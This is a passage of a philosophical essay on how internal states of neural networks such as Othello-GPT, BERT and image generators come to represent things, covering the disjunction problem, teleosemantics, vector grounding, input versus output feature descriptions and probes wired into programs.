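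A new input is a strong test only if it changes something that the map could have relied on but the proposed algorithm ignores, such as the names in a sentence or the kind of objects in a pair. Held-out sentences with familiar names didn't expose the false match. In the equality task, the inputs were random vectors that almost never repeat, and maps for untrained networks still scored more than 80% on new ones. The maps that found parasite features also worked on held-out examples.

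This requirement also explains why we should somewhat prefer simple maps. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a match will extend to new inputs only if its vehicles are native to how the system works, so that a new pair of objects puts the system in the right internal state without the researcher's help. Linear maps may often pick out such vehicles, but this can vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Successful prediction is more direct evidence than the form of the map.

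The board structure in Othello-GPT does well by these standards. The algorithm has a variable for each square and computes the legal moves from the board. The directions for each square came from probes trained on the state of the board, not from a search for directions that would change the network's moves, so there was little chance that the map itself had learned the right moves. The match between the algorithm and the network also extends to boards that no legal game could reach.

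The depth structure in Stable Diffusion is harder to test because we have no comparable algorithm for turning a layout into a picture. We can predict that an object should appear farther away after an edit, but not every change in size, blur and overlap that should follow. Even a partial algorithm would help. If it had a variable for each object's depth, for instance, we could predict that swapping the depths of two overlapping objects would change which one hides the other, but not their colours or identities.

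## Error, function and what fixes the content

A structure can play a clear role in a computation and still respond to the wrong things. Suppose an image classifier has an internal state that switches on for pictures of dogs and makes the network output "dog". The state also switches on for pictures of horses in bad light. It seems to represent dogs and to be mistaken about these horses, but it might instead represent "dog or horse in bad light", in which case it is right every time. The difficulty of ruling out the second reading is known as the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a standard test for theories of content.

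### Why correlation favours the wrong answer

Suppose the classifier is shown 1,000 pictures: 480 of dogs, 20 of horses in bad light and 500 of other things. The state switches on for all the dogs and badly lit horses, and for nothing else. It carries 0.88 bits of information about whether the picture shows a dog, and 1 bit about whether it shows a dog or a badly lit horse. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, this one would represent the disjunction "dog or badly lit horse".

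If a state represented whatever switches it on, no state could ever be wrong. A better probe wouldn't solve this. Reading the state as "dog" gives 98% accuracy on these pictures, and reading it as the disjunction gives 100%. The missing 2% are mistakes only if we have already decided that the state is about dogs.

Defining a state's content instead as whatever triggers it in good conditions, such as daylight, is circular, because which conditions are good depends on what the state represents. Daylight is good for telling dogs from horses but poor for detecting both dogs and badly lit horses, so calling it good assumes that the state represents only dogs.

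Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces through books of 1987 and 1990, is that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend. Horses trigger the state only because they can look like dogs. It represents dogs because horses would stop triggering it if dogs did, but dogs would still trigger it if horses stopped.

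We can break these links in a network, but the result depends on how we do it. Destroying the weights that detect doglike outlines breaks both links. Training the network to suppress the state whenever it detects clear canine detail might stop most dogs from activating the state, while the badly lit horses still activate it. Applying Fodor's condition therefore requires a further reason to prefer the first kind of change.

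Robert Rupert suggested comparing how efficiently different things trigger a state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs trigger it more efficiently than distant foxes on a dark night. In the classifier, though, dogs and badly lit horses both trigger the state every time. Horses in general trigger it much less often, but comparing them with dogs assumes that bad light isn't part of the content.

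### Moving the vehicle towards the truth

Harding's third criterion, Misrepresentation, requires that an activation h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property Z for some input s. This happens when the activations as a whole carry information about Z, but later layers use h(s) as if it indicated a false value. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT could not misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, because it would not represent parts of speech at all.

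Harding turns this into an experiment.

1. Take the true probabilities p(s) of the labels. In "John danced waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is certainly a noun.
2. Find an intervention a that moves the predictions of every successful and plausible probe g towards the truth: KL(p(s) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < KL(p(s) ‖ g(h(s))).
3. Check that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before.
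4. If the system's output improves, the original activation misrepresented Z.

Suppose BERT wrongly rejects a sentence in which "waltzes" is a noun, and a probe gives the word a 10% chance of being one. The probe's divergence from the truth is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, and an intervention that raises the chance to 80% reduces it to 0.32 bits. If BERT now accepts the sentence, its misclassification of the word helps to explain its mistake about the sentence. If BERT still rejects the sentence, that explanation fails, even though the probe correctly detected something verb-like in the activation.

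An improvement after an intervention is weak evidence when the output has only two values, because any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right. Researchers should therefore compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. They can also test whether it causes errors where it should. In "Mary waltzes across the room", for example, "waltzes" is a verb, so pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT wrongly reject the sentence.

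Harding's definition also covers errors of confidence. In another invented example, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and interprets "she" as the patient. When "she" is replaced with "he", it interprets "he" as the doctor. This may be because GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't settle the doctor's gender, so we might set the true probabilities at 50% male and 50% female. The activation would then be wrong because it favours one answer, and correcting it would mean making the probes less certain.

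However, Harding's test doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because the researcher chooses both the property and the task. If the classifier's task is to name animals, pushing the state towards "not a dog" for a badly lit horse should improve the output. But if the task is to predict the labels written by careless annotators who also mistook these horses for dogs, the same push would make the output worse. The test can find errors once we have a standard of success, but we still need a reason to say that one standard is the network's own.

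### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation, partly because a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. The upside-down map is accurate but misleads its owner. A map of Toronto that gets everything wrong except the highways works perfectly for a driver who stays on them. Yetman concludes that whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure, which also depend on how the system uses the representation. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, because nobody can know something untrue.

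These objections work well against the idea that every failure comes from a false representation, but less well against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map is wrong about the side streets, so the example depends on maps being capable of error. As for knowledge, a person who knows that the shop is open has an internal state that would have been false if the shop had closed early. We wouldn't then call that state knowledge, but the same vehicle could have carried the same content.

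Leaving error out also brings back the disjunction problem. Yetman's conditions tie a state's content to behaviour related to some feature z. The classifier's output "dog" looks like dog-related behaviour, but the conditions don't rule out its being behaviour related to dogs and badly lit horses. Since Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient, the state could satisfy them for both contents.

Causal abstraction faces the same problem. If the algorithm we attribute to a network has the exceptions built in, none of the network's responses count as errors. That algorithm corresponds to "dog or horse in bad light", while a simpler one that fits the network less exactly corresponds to "dog". We can find errors only if we prefer the simpler algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest a reason to prefer it besides its simplicity, which they connect with the philosopher Cameron Buckner. If a larger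 system treats a response as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm is an ideal towards which the network moves.

Training can provide this kind of correction. If the training pictures include badly lit horses labelled "horse", the loss rises whenever the network labels one "dog", and the weights change to make that less likely. More training would bring the state's content closer to "dog" and further from "dog or badly lit horse". Once developers freeze the weights, nothing corrects the remaining mistakes. To say that the finished network still makes errors, we have to appeal to its history or to the people who use it.

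### Function as the standard

Biologists have a similar standard for organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. According to the selected-effects theory, pumping is its function because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why hearts still exist. On this theory, a heart is defective if it can't pump, but not if it pumps without making the sound.

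Teleosemantics applies this idea to content. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version relies mainly on natural selection and explains a state's content by what must be true for the parts of the organism that respond to the state to do their jobs. Fred Dretske's 1988 version gives a larger role to learning. A state that already correlates with something acquires the function of indicating it when learning gives the state control over behaviour because of that correlation.

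A state's function can distinguish what it represents from what it correlates with, even when the state is usually wrong. Suppose rustling leaves cause nine out of ten of a rabbit's alarm states and a fox causes the other. The state correlates better with leaves, but evolution preserved it because it helped rabbits escape foxes. It therefore represents danger, and most of its activations are false alarms. This may be a good arrangement, since running from leaves takes little energy and ignoring a fox can be fatal.

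Nicholas Shea's account, which Harding uses as an example of a theory that fits the three criteria, combines these ideas. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has been stabilised by evolution, by learning, or by its contribution to keeping the system in existence. A state has a certain content if its correlation with that content helps to explain how the system performs the task function. In a reply to critics, Shea says that task functions identify which of a system's many outputs count as successes, and that correct representation is supposed to explain those successes.

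This handles the horses fairly well. Suppose the training pictures included no horses in bad light. The state survived training because it responded to dogs and helped the network to label them. Its tendency to respond to badly lit horses made no difference to the loss, so that tendency doesn't help explain why the state persisted. The state's content is therefore "dog" rather than "dog or badly lit horse", and the network will make an error the first time it is shown a badly lit horse.

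Properties that always occurred together during training are harder to separate. If every dog in the training set had a fluffy outline and nothing else did, responding to fluffy outlines and responding to dogs would have lowered the loss equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for frogs. Evolution may have selected the frog's visual system for locating flies, or for locating black dots, which were usually flies and so fed the frog.

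Shea replies by preferring the correlation that explains success most directly. Dots are useful to the frog only because they tend to be food, so the correlation with food explains the frog's survival more directly than the correlation with dots does. Similarly, if the classifier's task is to identify dogs, fluffy outlines help it only because they correlate with dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, go further and consider it misguided to make the traditional demand for fully determinate content in a scientific theory. But "dog" and "fluffy outline" predict different behaviour when the classifier is shown a hairless dog. Where experiments can distinguish two contents, it is worth doing them before accepting that the choice is indeterminate.

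### What training stabilises

Function should be easier to establish for a network than for a frog, because developers write down the quantity that training minimises. Harding warns that modern language models complicate this. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, later stages use different objectives, and users then apply the model to tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Companies and researchers also select among whole models by abandoning the less successful ones.

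Pretraining stabilises whatever helps to predict the next piece of text. If most of the training text says that a certain king had six fingers, and he had five, a model does better by predicting "six". A state that pretraining favoured for this reason performs its function even though it doesn't match the facts about the king. Later training may reward "five" instead. The same state could then acquire a new function without much change in what a probe decodes from it.

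Prompts can apparently change what counts as correct without changing any weights. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the colour range, and then asked it to name colours from another part. As Yetman reports, the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. The model did just as well, at 36%, when the researchers rotated the colours so that every code had a different name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. In the rotated version, a name that is correct by the examples is wrong for the colour people see.

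Harding leaves open whether learning from a prompt is the kind of stabilising process that Shea's account needs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can be. They cite evidence that some transformers process a series of examples by running a form of optimisation internally, and suggest that this could select activations for their fit to the task. However, an activation that the network produces once and then discards has no record of past successes to explain its persistence. It may be safer to say that pretraining stabilised a general ability to adopt the standard a prompt sets. The function then comes from training and the prompt supplies the details, much as someone who has learned to read maps can use an unfamiliar one.

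### Text or the world

If training on text could give internal states only the function of predicting text, a language model's states would not represent dogs or kings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and begins to answer in their place. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have only the meaning the castaways read into them.

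The vector grounding problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière call it, is how a vector in a neural network could refer to something in the world without depending on an interpreter. Researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. In four of them, a word is linked to sensory images, to other words, to a conversation partner's usage or to a database, but each of these links leads only to more representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, a link to the thing itself, solves the problem. On their account, the vector must carry information about the thing, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

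Text can provide information about the world indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. A language model likewise learns from what people write. Their experience of the world shapes that writing, so the model's states can carry information about the world.

Function is harder to establish, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments for it. The simpler one concerns training after pretraining. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with fewer falsehoods, and developers then adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. This favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states then have a function that depends on how the world is, even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

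The argument's weak point is its reliance on judges, who reward what they believe. A state that tracks their beliefs would do as well as one that tracks the facts, and better wherever the judges are wrong. The same problem arose with the careless annotators. Shea's preference for the most direct explanation doesn't settle whether the state represents the facts or the judges' beliefs, because the judges' approval, not the truth, directly determines what survives. The argument is stronger when something other than opinion determines the reward, as when a program must pass a test or a robot must pick up a cup.

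The other argument is more tentative and concerns pretraining alone. Because the same state of the world can be described in a great many ways, a model would need much less capacity to infer the underlying situation and predict the text from that than to memorise which sentences follow which. Training would then favour states that track the situation because they help with prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, and their main example is Othello-GPT. There is good evidence that this model did more than memorise. When researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal, compared with 99.99% for the original.

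But Othello-GPT can't show whether such a state is about the text or the world, because a correct list of moves fixes the board. The transcript and the game would differ if the transcripts contained misprints. Suppose a clerk wrote down the wrong square and the players carried on from the real position. A model trained on many such transcripts would predict later moves better if its internal board came to match the real one rather than the one the misprint implied. Finding such a match would support the view that the state is about the game rather than the transcript.

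Adding pictures to the training data doesn't guarantee contents about the world either. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP has such contents, because its training rewards only matching pictures with captions. A similar doubt applies to Stable Diffusion, whose training rewards removing noise. The pretraining argument partly answers it. Depth affects how objects overlap and shrink in photographs, so a structure that tracks depth could have survived training because it helped to predict what the noise was hiding. Its original function would then be to describe the scene in a photograph. If developers also chose among models by how coherent their generated pictures were, that selection may have added the function of instructing later layers.

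One objection to the vector grounding argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute to Jumbly Grindrod, is that pretraining accounts for most of what language models can do, so later training is too marginal to be what gives them meaning. They reply that ability and meaning are separate. A simple organism can have meaningful internal states, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of correctness without making a system much more capable.

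*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. In explaining a network's behaviour, grounding has the more modest role of giving a reason to call some internal states true and others false. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

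In a comment on a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader worries that the two conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as a car's cruise control, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A defender of the conditions could accept that such a controller represents speed in a minimal way. Representation would then be common, though still much rarer than correlation. In the post itself, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all, so both "dog" and "dog or horse in bad light" could be poor translations of what the classifier's state represents.

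### Swampman and a network with lucky weights

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a perfect copy of him, called Swampman, who would talk as Davidson did. *What really lives in the swamp* sets out the resulting argument against teleosemantics, which is that Swampman seems to have representations even though his internal states were never selected for anything.

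Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a Swampman case for a language model. Developers train one network normally and give another random starting weights that, by coincidence, exactly match the trained network's. The two networks answer every question the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained network's states represent nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Shea accepts the same conclusion about Swampman at the moment of his creation. Both accounts allow content to appear quickly once learning begins.

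In a second version, the lucky network goes through pretraining but not the later stages, and pretraining happens to leave it with the fully trained network's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it has only the contents that pretraining can provide. States that got their content from later training in the normal network have none in the lucky one. (An ordinary copy of a model's file is different, because the copy has its weights as a result of the original's training.)

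They also say, less convincingly, that the lucky network's states initially carry no information about the world. As soon as people type questions into it, its activations vary with what they write, exactly as the trained network's do, but unlike the trained network it has no function.

These coincidences will never happen, but if one did, every probe, ablation and swap would give the same result on both networks. So if history fixes content, no experiment on a finished network can fully establish what its states represent. Researchers would also need to know how it was trained, and those details are secret for many commercial models.

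Rosa Cao points out that historical accounts fit poorly with scientific practice, since neuroscientists and psychologists freely attribute representations without first investigating a system's past. We can partly reconcile the accounts with the practice by separating what a state does from why the system has it. The lucky network's state for Paris would still combine with other states to produce correct answers about France, and the explanation of that process would be the same for both networks. But only the trained network would have the state because it helped to produce correct answers.

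### Content and the explainer's purposes

If people used the lucky network to answer geography questions, their purposes would provide a standard for what counts as a mistake, even though the network's history doesn't. Some philosophers think content always depends at least partly on purposes in this way.

Frances Egan argued in 2014 that theorists attribute content to a system's internal states as part of explaining the system, and that content isn't a property those states have by themselves. On this view, the mathematics of the classifier is a fact about the network, while "dog" is an interpretation that connects the mathematics to the task we care about. The disjunction problem is then much less serious, because the choice of interpretation can depend on our purpose. "Dog" is better for explaining how the network labels photographs, and the disjunction may be better for predicting exactly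 when the state will switch on.

Harding describes turning the criteria into experiments as a possible form of "representational pragmatism", a term associated with Cao. This pragmatism still limits which interpretations are acceptable. In a passage Yetman quotes, Cao requires that changing a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its supposed content. Interpreting the classifier's state as "teapot" would fail this test, regardless of anyone's purposes.

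Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, doubts that we need a definition of representation to explain how scientists use it. Suppose we find a computer on a beach and want to know how it works. We might treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and describe one of its circuits as adding numbers. We would then be projecting the structure of arithmetic onto the machine and using it to model the machine's causes and effects. Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, in the same way. When they argue over what a pin-and-slot part represents, they are deciding which astronomical relationship best models the part's movement.

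Richmond regards this as a realist position, because the model has to match the system's actual causal structure. The position suits much interpretability research. For example, Nanda and colleagues could use the rules of Othello to predict the effects of their edits without first deciding whether Othello-GPT's states have content in a deeper sense.

It explains error less well. When a model and a machine disagree, either could be wrong. If the beach computer adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, it may have a broken circuit, or it may never have been an adding machine. We can settle this by finding out what its makers intended or what its users need, but then our answer depends on its function. Purposes and history are also less opposed than they look, because developers' purposes determine what training rewards, and those rewards shape the network.

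### Whether these theories presuppose representation

Even if function can settle what a state represents, it may not explain how a system comes to represent anything. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories, including teleosemantics, assume part of what such an explanation should provide.

1. Teleosemantics assigns content to states that selection favoured because of how the rest of the system used them.
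2. It therefore applies only to a system that already uses internal states to guide its behaviour.
3. Using a state as a guide is part of what it means to represent something.
4. If we explain this earlier use in the same way, we have to presuppose a still earlier one.

Wu thinks that an explanation of the first representation can't start by assuming a system that already uses representations. That would be like explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication. Every explanation has to start somewhere, and geneticists could explain inheritance by assuming genes because they weren't trying to explain genes. Wu offers no replacement theory, but sets two conditions for one. It must describe the earlier system without concepts that presuppose representation, and it must make the change to representation intelligible in those terms.

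Neural networks give us a reason to question the third step. In an untrained network with random weights, later layers already respond to earlier ones. Training then changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. We can describe both processes in arithmetic, without mentioning content. If "use" means only that later layers causally depend on earlier ones, teleosemantics can start from a system that represents nothing and explain how some of its states acquire functions.

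Wu's notion of use is more demanding. The system's operations must be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position in a statistical pattern, and an error must count as a failure within the system's organisation, not just for an observer. The classifier with frozen weights doesn't meet the second requirement, since nothing in it detects that the horse isn't a dog. The loss measures such errors during training, but this meets the requirement only if we count the training procedure as part of the system. Harding and Shea require neither, so Wu's argument is partly about a stronger notion of representation than theirs.

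Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did badly when familiar word patterns didn't match the logical structure, but doesn't claim to prove that the models lack this stronger kind of representation. The studies are poor evidence about today's much more capable models. Wu expects a system with real representations to follow the content even when the statistics favor a different answer, which is still a useful test. Othello-GPT followed the content when researchers edited its internal board into positions that no legal game could reach. Its predictions mostly obeyed the rules, even though no transcript in its training data could have shown which moves are legal from such a board.

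## Position in the wider system: one structure, different consumers

Othello-GPT's later layers use its internal board to produce legal moves, which is much of the reason for calling the structure a board. But developers often modify trained networks by attaching new output layers, retraining old ones or adding probes. An activation can then keep exactly the same values while its effects change completely. Whether its content also changes depends on whether content is determined by the processing that produces the activation, the processing that responds to it, or its relations to all the network's other states.

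### Producers and consumers

*Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates the first two options with a monkey's alarm call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and those that respond are the consumers. On Ruth Millikan's account, the consumers' behaviour determines the content, so the call means whatever must be true for their response to help them survive. If they respond by diving into bushes, which works well against eagles but poorly against snakes, the call means that an eagle is near, even if the caller cries out at any large dark shape overhead.

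The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that Millikan treats them as devices that evolved to cooperate, where each depends on the other in order to do its own job. In a neural network, the upstream system would be the producer and the downstream system the consumer.

On Karen Neander's producer-based account, a sensory state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's state therefore represents small, dark, moving things. For Millikan, it represents food, because the frog's strike does its job only when it catches food. Neander's account builds on the selected-effects theory of function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes her 1991 version of that theory.

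The encyclopedia separates the question of why a state represents anything from the question of why it represents one thing and not another. Perhaps a state needs a consumer to represent anything, while the producer's function helps determine what it represents.

Neander's and Millikan's accounts both rely on functions, and philosophers disagree about whether training can supply them. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that networks don't undergo natural selection and questions whether their training is the kind of learning that can give internal states a representational function. If it isn't, neither account applies to networks unless it is modified.

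### What switches a feature on and what it does

The choice between producers and consumers matters because what activates a structure in a language model often differs from what the structure promotes. Most of the evidence comes from features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly, but recent studies also describe features by their effects on the output.

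In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways. They multiplied a feature's vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every word, to list the words the feature points towards. They also boosted the feature during real runs and recorded the words whose scores rose most. One feature was active in text about business competition but promoted the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

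They then compared descriptions based on activating texts (input descriptions) with those based on outputs (output descriptions) for 100 features. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. Input descriptions were better for predicting what would activate a feature, while output descriptions were better for recognising text that the model wrote with the feature boosted.

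Output descriptions also helped to find inputs that activate features. Some features seem dead because nothing in a large collection of texts activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the words these features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write and test both kinds of description. Both descriptions passed for 215 features.

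| Relation between input and output | Share of features | What activated one such feature | What it promoted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The two studies' figures depend heavily on how the researchers defined their categories. Someone could reasonably count tourism and Malibu as one topic, which would raise the 29.3% considerably.

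On Millikan's account, a feature's content also differs from the list of words it promotes. Promoting "Malibu" helps a model predict text about tourism, so the feature's content could be that the text is about tourism, which is also what activates it. Promoting "whilst" helps when the writer uses British English, so that would be the best candidate for the third feature's content, although "progress" is poor evidence of it. The two accounts can therefore agree even when a feature's input and output have different labels.

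Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words (or word-pieces) that its vector points towards most strongly. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how far boosting the feature raises the listed word that the model then ranks highest. Each word gets the value

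P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is its probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the boost minus P without it.

One feature that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature pointing towards "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. (Words that are not on a feature's list can still activate it when its input score is 0.) High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few features scored highly on both.

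Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. Their baseline was another group's published results. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the strictest filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The output score is clearly useful, but these gains are smaller than the reported two- to threefold improvement.

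### Conceptual role and holism

On a third view, conceptual-role semantics, a state's content depends on its causes, its effects and its relations to other states together. Ned Block defended a version in 1986 in which a state's role includes its part in perception, reasoning and decisions. In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea to language models, arguing that relations among a model's internal states can give those states meaning even without direct links to things in the world. On their account, we have to examine how the states relate to one another to find out what they mean, because we can't work that out from the model's architecture, training data or objective.

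The best-known objection, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore developed in the early 1990s, is that this makes meaning far too unstable.

1. Suppose that a state's content is its whole role in the system.
2. That role includes its links, direct or indirect, to all the other states.
3. Any change to the system alters some of these links.
4. Any change to the system therefore changes the content of every state connected to the altered part, which may be all of them.

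Suppose developers correct a model that identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia. By this reasoning, they have also changed what its states for "Australia", "capital" and perhaps "dog" mean. We couldn't even say that the old and new models contradict each other about Australia, because no state of one would mean the same as any state of the other.

One reply is that only some links define a meaning. Being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, while being likely to eat alone is not. But philosophers have no agreed way to separate these links from the rest, and nothing in a network's weights marks the difference. Another reply is that contents can be similar without being identical, so "Australia" has nearly the same meaning in the two models. Fodor and Lepore answered that we can't compare two roles without first identifying something they share.

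Causal abstraction suggests a more modest approach for networks, in which researchers specify an algorithm and count only the links it includes. The states for "Australia" in the two models could then have the same role in an algorithm that looks up capitals, even though one model has stored the wrong city. This avoids the instability, but it gives up the claim that the whole role matters and makes the content depend on the researcher's choice of algorithm.

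Conceptual-role semantics also has trouble explaining error. If a state's role consists of everything it actually does, then its apparent mistakes are part of that role and don't count as mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for causal roles in general, because a part can't have the causal role of doing something it has no disposition to do. Some philosophers therefore appeal to a state's normal role, but they then have to say what makes a role normal, and task functions are one possible answer.

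### Two modules on one frozen network

Suppose developers train a network to detect water on roads from photographs, then freeze its weights. A direction in its last hidden layer responds to shiny road surfaces. One team trains a module that uses this layer to set a speed limit, and another trains a module that uses a copy of the layer to close the skylights of a nearby building. The speed module succeeds when it slows traffic on slippery roads, and the skylight module succeeds when it keeps out rain.

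| Why the road is shiny | "There is water on the road" | "The road is slippery" | "It is raining" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | True | True | True |
| A street-cleaning lorry | True | True | False |
| Spilt oil | False | True | False |

On Neander's account, the direction means that there is water on the road, whichever module reads it, because the frozen network's training rewarded it for detecting water there. On Millikan's account, it means "slippery" for the speed module and "raining" for the skylight module, so a photograph of spilt oil produces a single pattern of numbers that is correct for the speed module and mistaken for the skylight module. Conceptual-role semantics also gives the direction two contents, since it has different effects in the two copies.

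For Neander, the relevant system ends at the frozen layer; for Millikan, it also includes the module; and for a conceptual-role theorist, it includes everything that interacts with the direction. If both modules ran on the same copy of the network, the direction would have one wider role instead of two. On the conceptual-role view, its content could therefore depend on whether the teams shared a copy.

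Millikan's account fits this case imperfectly. On that account, the producer and consumer should have adapted to each other, but here only the modules adapted. A defender could reply that each team kept the frozen network because it worked well with the module, which is a kind of selection for the pair.

Brains reuse structures in a similar way. Baker and colleagues mention a region of the visual system that may have evolved to represent faces and objects but now helps people to read. Learning can supply new functions, so Neander's account needn't imply that this region represents only faces and objects. The frozen network, however, learned nothing from its new use.

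### A depth decoder and an encrypted file

Suppose someone permanently attaches a trained depth decoder, similar to the probes that Chen and colleagues used, to an image generator. The program now produces a depth map with every picture, but the pictures themselves don't change.

On Neander's account, attaching the decoder makes no difference, because whether the structure represents depth depends on whether training gave the generator's early layers the function of tracking depth. On Millikan's account, the decoder is a new consumer, so the structure can represent depth for the decoder even if the generator's own later layers ignore it. If the later layers do use it, the structure may have both directive content for them (put the chair in front of the wall) and descriptive content for the decoder (the chair is in front of the wall). On conceptual-role semantics, the structure gains a new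 role in the enlarged program but keeps its existing role within the generator.

We therefore have to say whether we mean the generator, which ends at the finished picture, or the enlarged program, which also includes the decoder and its map. The decoder's success shows that depth information is available in the generator, but only the enlarged program has to use it.

The encrypted file that Baker and colleagues describe likewise depends on a decoder, since it represents its original contents only for people with the key. It also shows how this idea can fail. A simple cipher compares each bit of a message with a bit of a secret key, writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Repeating the step with the same key recovers the message. The encrypted file might be 0110, for example.

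- The key 0011 turns it into 0101.
- The key 1100 turns it into 1010.

For every four-bit message, there is a key that turns this file into that message. If we could choose the key after seeing the file, the file would contain every message of its length, and so none in particular. The information the file carries also depends on the key. If the sender chose the key at random, the file alone carries no information about the message, but the file and the key together determine it.

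A depth decoder avoids this problem if it works on new pictures. Its weights are the same for every picture, so the layout of a new room has to come from the activation. But the decoder still differs from the recipient of an encrypted message. The sender encrypts the message so that the recipient can read it, which makes them cooperating producer and consumer. Nobody shaped the generator's activations to suit the decoder, so whoever attaches it is more like a person who can tell from chimney smoke that a neighbour is at home.

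### A probe that becomes part of the machine

A researcher trains a probe on a language model to predict whether a user is describing a medical emergency, and monitors its readings. The model's later layers don't use the direction the probe reads. The developers then connect the probe to the program so that a high reading displays an emergency phone number above the reply.

The wiring changes neither the activation for a given message nor the probe's accuracy. But it does change the result of a test of use. Removing the direction had no effect before the wiring, and now it makes the phone number disappear.

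On Neander's account, the wiring doesn't immediately change the content, because the layers that produce the activation have the same history as before. On Millikan's account, the program's only consumer before the wiring was the researcher, who used the probe much as a nurse uses a thermometer. The wiring gives the program a consumer of its own. This consumer has no past successes at first, but Millikan allows new devices to inherit functions from whatever produced them, so the developers' purpose could give it a function. On conceptual-role semantics, the structure gains a role in the program's decisions when the developers connect the wire and loses that role if they disconnect it.

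Before the wiring, the boundary of the system depends on what we want to explain. The model alone is enough to explain its replies, but we also need the laptop and the researcher to explain how the researcher noticed an emergency. After the wiring, even an explanation of the program's own behaviour has to include the probe.

Brain–computer interfaces work in much the same way. Engineers find a pattern of brain activity they can decode, such as one that accompanies an intended movement, and use it to control a robotic arm. They don't need to know whether the brain already uses the pattern. But Baker and colleagues cite research on macaques suggesting that the patterns that work well for such devices are largely ones already well established in the brain, and they suggest this is because the brain already uses them. A newly wired probe might work for the same reason, so its success doesn't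 show that the structure had no earlier consumers.

Further training with the wire in place could also change the producer. If the developers penalised the program whenever it failed to show the number in an emergency, the earlier layers would adapt to make the probe's readings more accurate. On Neander's account, the structure would then acquire the function of responding to emergencies.

### A structure without readers

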